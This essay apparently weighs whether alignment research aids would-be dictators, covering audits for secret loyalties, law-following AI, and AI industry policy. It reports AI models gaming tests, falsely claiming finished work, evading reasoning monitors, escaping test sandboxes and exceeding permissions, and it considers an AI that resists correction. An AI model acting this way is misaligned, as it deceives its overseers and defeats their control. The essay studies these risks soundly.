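One commenter thought that about 90 per cent of *The Alignment Trap* applied equally well to AI that seizes power for itself. A misaligned system could coordinate with copies of itself and handle vast amounts of information, just as a dictator's obedient system could. On this view, alignment has to come first, because limits on the owners of AI, such as a law that forbids using it against parliament, won't restrain an AI that nobody can control.

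But some of those limits don't require aligned AI. 80,000 Hours suggests making companies disclose what their systems can do and how they use them, giving legislators and auditors access to the best systems, and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no one country controls all the computing power. An employee who wants to report a plot needs legal protection and somebody to tell, whether or not the company's AI is aligned.

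The defenders of alignment are partly right, because preventing human misuse of power is more valuable if alignment succeeds. Protecting whistleblowers may not require aligned AI, but stopping a human plot achieves much less if AI is going to take over anyway. Aligning AI is also worth less if a dictator will control it.

Work on power concentration may need to start before anyone knows whether alignment will succeed. Legislatures can take years to pass disclosure rules, and governments sign contracts with AI companies long before the systems can replace soldiers. If people wait for proof that AI is obedient, its owners might by then be strong enough to block the rules. Even if nothing else can go well without alignment, the next person might do more good working on something else if enough others are already working on alignment.

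Many of the same rules would also help against misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements", which include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Similarly, a clerk who checks the elderly woman's statements against the bank's records would catch both her thieving nephew and the assistant that forged a receipt.

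Institutions have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Whether people misuse AI depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that once someone has released a hostile system powerful enough to defeat humanity, no social arrangement can do much about it. Laws are a better substitute for alignment if AI gains power gradually, because people then have time to notice and refuse to hand over more.

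### AI that refuses to help

Another way to escape the dilemma is to build AI that follows instructions only within limits. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law. To keep AI from helping with power grabs, it also recommends looking for weaknesses in model specs, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers.

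Building AI that follows the law and refuses to help tyrants requires alignment research, because an AI that can't reliably follow its owner's instructions can't reliably follow the law either. People who want such AI therefore have a reason to support at least some of the research that critics say tyrants would benefit from. Settling who decides what the AI should refuse is a harder problem.

Relying on the law means a company doesn't have to choose values for everyone, because legislatures and courts have already made many of the decisions. But a law-following AI is only as good as the law. In China, it would follow the rules on socialist core values. A ruler who controls parliament could change the law first and then give the orders. Even if the law stays the same, plotters might find legal ways to gain power, and Forethought's robots show what can happen when people disagree about what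 the law requires. Law-following AI therefore offers the most protection against an openly illegal coup in a country with decent laws, and much less against an elected leader who removes the checks on his power one at a time.

A company could instead tell its AI never to help anyone seize power illegitimately. This would cover some legal power grabs, but the AI would have to distinguish an emergency measure from the start of a dictatorship, often while seeing only a small part of the plan. If it refused too readily, it might not help a legitimate government stop a coup. The company would also be writing a rule that might have to stop its own chief executive.

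Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 refuses some harmful requests even when they come from its designers. That is encouraging, but the designers can retrain the model, so its refusals restrain them only if something prevents retraining. If nobody can ever retrain the model, though, nobody can correct it if it turns out to have the wrong aims, so protecting against a bad owner seems to conflict with protecting against a bad AI.

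A possible compromise is to let people change the AI's basic rules only if several institutions agree, such as the company, a regulator and a court, and to publish every change. People could still correct the AI, but no one could rewrite its rules alone. Constitutions deal with a similar problem by making amendments slow and public. The compromise would work only if the institutions were independent of one another and nobody could secretly train a second copy, so it needs good security and trustworthy records as much as it needs aligned AI.

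A more radical design would have AI serve people in general rather than a single master, and resist anyone who tried to take it over, much as a constitutional court is supposed to outlast the governments it restrains. But judges die or retire and can be replaced, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values might treat an attempt to fix them as a coup. The design would lower the risk of human takeover but raise the risk of AI takeover, which makes sense only if one is already quite confident about alignment.

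### One audit for two dangers

Alignment audits avoid much of this conflict. Suppose a company has trained a model that will help design its successor, and the defence ministry wants to buy that successor. Auditors examine the training data and test the current model in many situations, including some where it could secretly change what the successor learns. In one test, it does. The model may have learned the wrong aim by accident, or an employee may have trained it to serve him. The auditors don't have to know which before they stop the company from using the model.

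Davidson argues that many measures that make it hard for insiders to plant a secret loyalty also make it hard for a misaligned AI, or people it has manipulated, to pass its aims on to later models. He thinks security against tampering and clear rules for AI in government and the military would also reduce both dangers.

Who can be trusted to run an audit depends on whether the aim is to find accidental misalignment or a loyalty that someone planted in the model. A company that fears accidental misalignment usually wants to find it, so its own staff can do much of the auditing. An executive who planted a loyalty wants the audit to find nothing, so the auditors need to be independent of the company and able to demand its training data. Alignment researchers can improve the auditing tools, but someone else has to persuade governments or companies to let outsiders use them.

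Outsiders who can't get the data are in a weaker position. Ball and Hackemann want tests that need no help from the developer. Such tests could show that a model suppresses a wide range of political information, but they would probably do worse at finding a narrow loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests mostly missed.

An audit for hidden aims would also find nothing if a leader gave his orders openly. A model whose written rules require it to obey the president would pass the audit by obeying him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests routinely cover misuse by developers and by people who have stolen the model, as well as by ordinary users. For example, testers could pose as the chief executive and ask the model to delete records that auditors need.

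A would-be dictator could also audit his own AI to make sure it wouldn't betray him. If fear of betrayal deters him now, a reassuring result would make him bolder. This drawback of audits seems modest, because an audit that independent people can enforce would give them a chance to discover what he was doing.

Concern about coups could even lead to more alignment work. In an online exchange about Davidson's work, one participant hoped that governments would insist on many more audits to protect themselves from human plotters, and that the audits would also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

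### One project or many

The two aims conflict more sharply over how many organisations should build advanced AI. If a government merged its country's AI companies into one project, the project could delay a model to fix a safety problem without losing customers to a domestic rival. But the merger would put the best AI under one chain of command and remove rivals that might have detected a plot or helped to resist it.

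Davidson guesses that a single project would lower the risk from misaligned AI and raise the risk of human takeover. He thinks people who fear coups should be wary of opposing such a project, and people who fear misalignment should be wary of promoting one. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to create a single dominant project could be dangerous, because everyone would have more to lose by coming second. A merger in one country also would not by itself end the race with other countries. Its benefit for alignment therefore depends on whether the project has a large enough lead to slow down, and a plotter inside the project would also need a large lead.

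Openness involves a similar trade-off. When a company publishes the weights of a powerful model, independent researchers can study its safety and the company loses some of its advantage, but anyone can remove the model's safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are uncertain which effect would be larger, though they expect openness to affect the risks of takeover and misuse in opposite ways in at least some realistic cases.

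*The Alignment Trap* suggests keeping alignment research private, but this seems likely to backfire. The leading companies do much of the research, so they would still have access to it while their critics and smaller rivals lost theirs. One commenter accepted that alignment could help dictators but still thought it better for people to have more control over AI.

Someone who trusted one company to get far ahead and solve alignment might also oppose transparency, because it could let outsiders interfere. Davidson replies that no company or project deserves that much trust. He also argues that preventing human takeover could ease the race, because winning would bring less power and losing would be less frightening.

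### AI takeover after a coup

A human takeover might make an AI takeover less likely by ending the competition that leads developers to take risks. A critic raised this objection with Davidson, who had argued for work on coups partly because so few people do it. If a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be much less bad, stopping coups could do more harm than good. This depends on how much risk of AI takeover remains after a coup.

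One participant in the exchange expected much less risk of AI takeover to remain after a coup. The coup would end the race within the country, and its success would suggest that alignment was working, because an AI capable of seizing a country would have handed power to the person who gave the orders. But this does little to help the critic's case. If alignment was going well, AI takeover was probably unlikely even without the coup, so the dictatorship would mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over.

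A more sceptical participant thought the coup would prove less. The international race might continue, and a misaligned AI might leave a human leader in place for as long as he was useful. A world that let someone seize the United States would also have failed to adopt obvious precautions, including good security and alignment audits, and would probably have neglected other alignment work too. The more optimistic participant answered that a country far enough ahead might soon be able to stop its foreign rivals, but conceded that this wouldn't work if the race was close.

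Part of the disagreement was about words. Suppose the AI is certain to replace the dictator eventually but lets him believe he is in charge for a few years. The people living under the regime face the same future whether we call this an AI takeover or a human one. If we call it an AI takeover, human takeovers will look safe from AI because we have already excluded the ones that weren't, but if we call it a human takeover, a great deal of risk from AI remains.

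A person's attempt to seize power would probably make an AI takeover easier. Davidson expects a plotter to train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits, put it into the military without proper safeguards, and follow plans that the plotter doesn't fully understand. A misaligned AI could encourage such an attempt by offering ambitious people more power in return for more influence. Better alignment would make the plotter, rather than his AI, more likely to end up in charge, and so make it more important to prevent the attempt.

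The critic's argument is still a good reason to check how each anti-coup measure affects the risk of AI takeover. Independent audits and better security clearly don't increase that risk, but a campaign to keep several companies in the AI race might, especially if each of them would cut corners to stay there.

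## Whether more alignment research would help, and who would do it anyway

If alignment research achieved little, or if companies would do all of it without outside money, it would matter much less whether the research helps tyrants. Critics have made both claims. Some add that the research makes AI more dangerous, either by making it more useful or by adding stories of machines turning on people to the text AI learns from.

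### Safety scores that rose with size

An early doubt was how anyone would know the research was working. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced each model's results to a single capability score, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical.

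Researchers commonly used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1 per cent. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the two alignment tests correlated with capability about as closely as ability tests did with each other. Around half of the safety tests in the study had a high correlation with capability, according to *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a summary of the study. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in safety scores as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

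This is better evidence about the tests than about the research. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward the answers people like, which include clever ones. An assistant that forged receipts for an elderly woman would do well on both if the receipts looked real. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, these tests don't capture them. The models they studied, such as Llama 3, are also long out of date.

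Their summary advises researchers to choose safety problems that scaling up models doesn't solve. This is good advice about marginal value, because companies will fix the other problems anyway as they build bigger models, and a donor who pays for the same improvements adds nothing.

### Faults that training has reduced

Since then, researchers have measured some large improvements in behaviour that matters more for safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about a written set of rules before acting. The aim was to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 0.4 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent before the training.

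But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they believed this. So part of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested. Nobody knows how large that part is, and a system waiting for a chance to seize power would also behave well when it thought it was being tested.

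OpenAI claimed a similar success when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it had built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Launch announcements are unlikely to include bad news, though, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of Astra suggested otherwise.

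The broadest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI systems invented the training methods. It covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a mistaken user). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the results.

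The team scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 after, the method closed half the gap. The team measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the improvements with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. So a method couldn't succeed by stopping a model from lying in only one kind of conversation. The team also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

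For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But some improvements were quite partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The team also didn't check whether the improvements would survive the long further training that companies use to make their products better at other tasks.

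This makes it hard to argue that alignment research does nothing about failures people can measure. It is much less clear whether the research reduces the chance that a model has a hidden, long-term aim, because such an aim might not show up on any of the benchmarks.

### Handing the research to AI

Chen and colleagues also give critics a new argument. If AI can do alignment research, perhaps nobody needs to train more people to do it.

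Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Running five automated researchers for two days cost about $960 in model fees, or roughly $4 an hour each, while one human researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

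Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the AI systems tried about 150 methods and kept the best. With that many attempts, the best result will be partly due to luck. But a person would need AI to propose and test 150 methods in two days, and so could not compete with AI at this sort of work.

The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the team reported as a success. The team thinks its automated researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

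Alignment also includes work that nobody knows how to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a popular plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They think the plan could still end with people confidently releasing a misaligned system, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research.

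Their reason is that somebody has to judge what all the test results imply about a system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter most. People are bad at this judgement, so they can't reliably teach it to AI by approving good answers. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, and AI may also make errors no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can see that it is being tested.

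Combining evidence from several tests can also mislead people. Suppose five tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but one in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Tests designed by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment research the mistake might lead someone to release the system before then.

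Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch most errors like these, but may not be able to when the work is harder to check.

Human researchers find these judgements difficult too, so the difficulty isn't a reason to leave everything to them. But people who can discover a failure that has no benchmark, or work out when to trust a machine's research, may add more than before, because cheap AI labour can't start on a failure until someone has found a way to measure it. A researcher who would have spent a career lowering sycophancy scores may soon add very little.

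### What companies already pay for

AI companies have a reason to pay for some alignment research, since customers don't want assistants that disobey them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

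Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had been trying to stop models from giving up too early, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its limits. The company therefore gave up a more capable product, at least for a while, because it was badly aligned, which is strong evidence that commercial companies will make real sacrifices for alignment.

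OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October. These sensible fixes made OpenAI less likely to let a model out by accident, but they did not change what the models would try to do.

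The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 were also faults that customers would notice. An elderly woman who finds that her assistant has forged a receipt will cancel her subscription, but she will remain a satisfied customer if she never finds out. A hidden aim that affects nothing until the system is powerful enough to act on it would not reduce its maker's sales. The market therefore gives companies little reason to look for such aims, though they may still do so because their staff are worried or they fear a disaster.

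OpenAI's planned fix for GPT-6.1 could make a hidden problem worse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company intends to reuse the same underlying model and reward it for correct behaviour. If the reward depends on what testers can see, the model may learn to exceed its limits less visibly, a danger that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann described in 2022.

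OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its safety document, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the programs that monitor its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because more capable models are harder to test and control.

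Honest reporting was one of the two areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 lacking. The new model may well report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but on at least one measure it does worse than the model OpenAI was already selling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and that the two companies are competing for the same business customers.

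Promises made in advance have not held up well either. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. A company that keeps such a promise alone may lose customers to one that never made it. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI wrote that alignment and monitoring weren't good enough for the industry to keep going at full speed for much longer. Both statements suggest the companies don't trust commercial incentives to produce enough alignment work in time.

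### What outside money adds

If companies fund the alignment research that improves their products, donors should fund the rest. Companies are probably least likely to fund research into failures that customers can't see, or outside checks that they would rather avoid.

In October, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. They found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed, even though OpenAI has far more money than both organisations combined and a strong interest in preventing a repeat of the Hugging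 Face attack.

A post on the blog The Counterfactual, however, argues that research can't absorb the billions that shares in AI companies may soon bring to philanthropy, because only a few thousand people work on the risks of AI and only 30 to 60 people decide on grants for the whole field. Coefficient Giving's technical team had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, and one of its grant-makers thought that the average grant had stayed about as good. If that is right, alignment had plenty of worthwhile projects that nobody had had time to assess. The next useful recruit may then be a grant-maker, and the large sums now available don't mean that every good project already has funding.

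The Counterfactual also argues that every technical advance is optional until the law requires companies to use it. This is overstated, because companies will adopt a method that costs little and improves their products. The argument is more convincing for methods that slow a company down or reveal something embarrassing. But legislators can't require a reliable test for hidden aims until someone has invented one, so the law isn't a substitute for the research.

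### Whether better alignment speeds AI up

Some critics object to alignment research because they think it works. Ren and colleagues set out two versions of this objection. One is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences also makes it cleverer. The other is that much of what companies call alignment amounts to "business alignment", such as teaching a model to summarise documents and write code as customers like. Ren and colleagues don't endorse either argument, and list both among the intuitions that they think can't settle whether alignment is worth studying.

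GPT-6.1 is an example of how the objection could be right. OpenAI withheld a capable model from the public because it was poorly aligned, so with better alignment methods OpenAI would have released it on time. When a company is careful enough to delay a model over alignment problems, solving those problems removes its reason to wait.

In this case the wait was short, since GPT-6.2 came out less than two months later. It also affected customers more than OpenAI, which used GPT-6.2 internally before releasing it, and an unreleased model can still help build the next one. If a company would have released its model on the same day anyway, worse alignment methods would only have made that model less aligned.

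The effect also depends on the kind of research. Work that makes agents better at long tasks without supervision makes them more valuable, and companies do a lot of it. Better methods for detecting hidden aims in a model add little to a product and can delay its release if they find one. Donors who worry about speeding AI up therefore have a reason to prefer research that companies neglect, where their money is also most likely to make a difference.

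### Stories about hostile AI

Alignment research could also backfire through the warnings it publishes. Language models learn from text, including many descriptions of AI systems that lie to their makers and seize power. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might imitate this behavior. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four fairly small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in the material about AI in their training text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most discussion of AI, along with sinister fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented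 documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. In one model's documents, AI systems gave in to a temptation to misbehave, and in the other's they resisted it.

The team then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the situations, and the team left out the rest to test whether the effects would spread to them.

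| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices a good deal, which is the best support for the critics. But the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the main training text, including science fiction and general discussion of AI. Fiction about dangerous AI, such as HAL 9000, would exist even if alignment researchers had published nothing, so we can't tell how much of the effect, if any, came from their writing.

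The extra stories of misbehaviour had surprisingly little effect. They raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations they described, each covered by nearly 2,800 documents, and made no difference in others. After the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, the harm lasted in some versions where the team added the stories late in training.

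Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which persisted through the further training. When the team then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these stories made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the stories only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Training on the stories also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, which is weak evidence against the idea that alignment always makes models more capable.

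These results come from models far weaker than those on sale, and the models only had to choose between two written options. Choosing the good option is much easier than acting well during a long task. But if the effect is real in larger models, the sensible response is to add better stories, which companies can do without asking anyone to stop writing about the danger. Finding out which stories work would take more alignment research.

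### The same tests for work on power concentration

Work on AI-enabled power concentration has no measured result comparable to the fall from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The closest is research on secret loyalties, in which Lamerton and Roger measured which audits found a planted loyalty and which missed it. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a disclosure law or a divided military command has made a coup less likely. 80,000 Hours considers alignment audits and security inside AI companies fairly tractable.

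This is a weaker objection to work on power concentration than it seems. Alignment researchers can't measure the chance of an AI takeover either, and their benchmarks may have little to do with it. Institutional safeguards have at least been used against human plotters for a long time, though never against plotters with an AI workforce. The more serious worry is that these safeguards would be too weak. 80,000 Hours thinks the pressures that concentrate power, such as AI replacing workers, may be very hard to change. It also warns that progress could be so fast that elections would be too infrequent to have much influence.

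If work on human misuse of power backfires, the damage also looks harder to correct than in alignment research. A company can add better stories to the next model's training data if stories about hostile AI do harm, but there is no similar fix if publicity about coups sets off the scramble for power that 80,000 Hours fears. People working on misuse of power therefore have more reason to test their plans on a small scale first.

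The case for outside money is much stronger when we consider who would otherwise pay. A company loses customers if its AI disobeys them, but it has no commercial reason to limit its own power. Others do have reasons to limit it. An army that buys robots wants to know that they aren't secretly loyal to the manufacturer, and a business customer doesn't want advice that favours the company that made its AI. Public officials sometimes act too. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. But a government may be much less keen to limit its own power than a company's, and then only opposition parties, charities and private donors are left to pay.

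Many of the largest future donors, including the OpenAI Foundation, will have got their money from AI companies. The Counterfactual reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A grant that made AI companies' products more reliable would probably raise the value of the donors' shares, while one that limited the companies' power might lower it. One reader of the post doubted that these donors' interests matched everyone else's. The donors may be sincere, but work on power concentration needs some funders with no financial stake in AI companies.

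A campaign against using AI to escape elections and courts will have rich opponents. According to The Counterfactual, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. Public opinion may be more helpful. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, only 24 per cent of voters treated AI as an important issue, compared with 75 per cent for democracy and 72 per cent for corruption. The campaign could appeal to voters' concerns about democracy and corruption, which would be hard for a campaign about misaligned machines.

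Few people have tried anything, so the first attempts would be worth making partly for what people would learn from them. A donor could pay independent auditors to ask each leading company for permission to search its training data for secret loyalties. If some agreed, the auditors would learn how well the search works on real products. If all refused, the donor would have spent very little, and legislators would know that voluntary audits weren't enough.

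## Whether concern about misalignment distracts from human abuses

Legislators will make audits compulsory only if they pay attention to what AI companies do. But many critics of the industry think that talk of AI with its own aims shifts attention from the companies and governments that own the AI to the machine itself. They also think it favours technical fixes that those companies control and crowds out discussion of surveillance, working conditions and discrimination.

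### The charge in 2023 and in 2026

A 2023 article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, made this case soon after OpenAI outlined its plan for "superalignment". It argued that alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue machines, when the same companies build the systems that do harm. It also argued that alignment "puts power in the wrong place", because engineers end up deciding which risks and values count. The article called for democratic institutions to make those decisions and to deal with exploited workers, misused data and authoritarian surveillance. It acknowledged that alignment research might be useful and objected mainly to the framing.

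Timnit Gebru makes a harsher version of the charge. She is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper and now runs her own research institute. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who warn of existential risk have accelerated the industry as much as anyone, by making its products look all-powerful and feeding an arms race with China.

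The attack on Hugging Face shows what the critics are worried about. "Rogue agents broke into a company" is true, but it makes the attack sound like a natural disaster and leaves out OpenAI's lax supervision, which would matter much more to a court deciding who should pay. Still, negligence doesn't explain why the agents knowingly exceeded their permissions, so an account that left out misalignment would also be incomplete.

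In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that companies use talk of extinction as a diversion. They point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that talks up its own dangers invites regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety. (One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.) These points weaken the charge but don't refute it, since a company could boast to investors about future superintelligence and still keep quiet about present faults.

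The charge of distraction might mean that the public worries less about present harms, that legislators neglect them, or that research money goes elsewhere. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence on whether the public is distracted comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

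Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have been lower than in the control group.

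| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the risk that some would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third study didn't replicate it. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction even if real. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

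This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people dismiss bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. The control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiment tested only the effect of hearing a little more. And participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

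The immediate harms in the experiments included bias, misinformation and unemployment. The experiments did not test whether reading about hostile AI makes people less worried about a president who controls an army of obedient robots.

Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to distract many people from human abuses. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action.

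### What legislators have passed

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done by 2024. Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of extinction had captured politicians' attention, we would expect them to have favored measures against catastrophic risks over measures against these other harms.

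Catastrophic risk has received more attention since then, but legislators have continued to pass laws on everyday harms. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and, in most cases, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. It will also impose requirements on AI used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission proposed rules for those uses in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and legislators kept them when they later added rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

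New York's RAISE Act addresses catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models, but the state also requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. It also forbids companies to offer AI therapy.

California offers slightly better evidence for the critics. Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or sack people. But in the same month as the veto, he signed a law on companion chatbots, and state rules against discriminatory hiring software took effect. Business groups had lobbied against the vetoed bill and Newsom called it too broad, so it probably would have failed even if nobody had been worried about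 misalignment.

A list of laws doesn't show what legislators would have done otherwise, or how well anyone enforces those laws. Müller and Spielkamp try to show influence more directly in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. That is a real channel of influence, but only one of the nine forums the senators held was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections and privacy.

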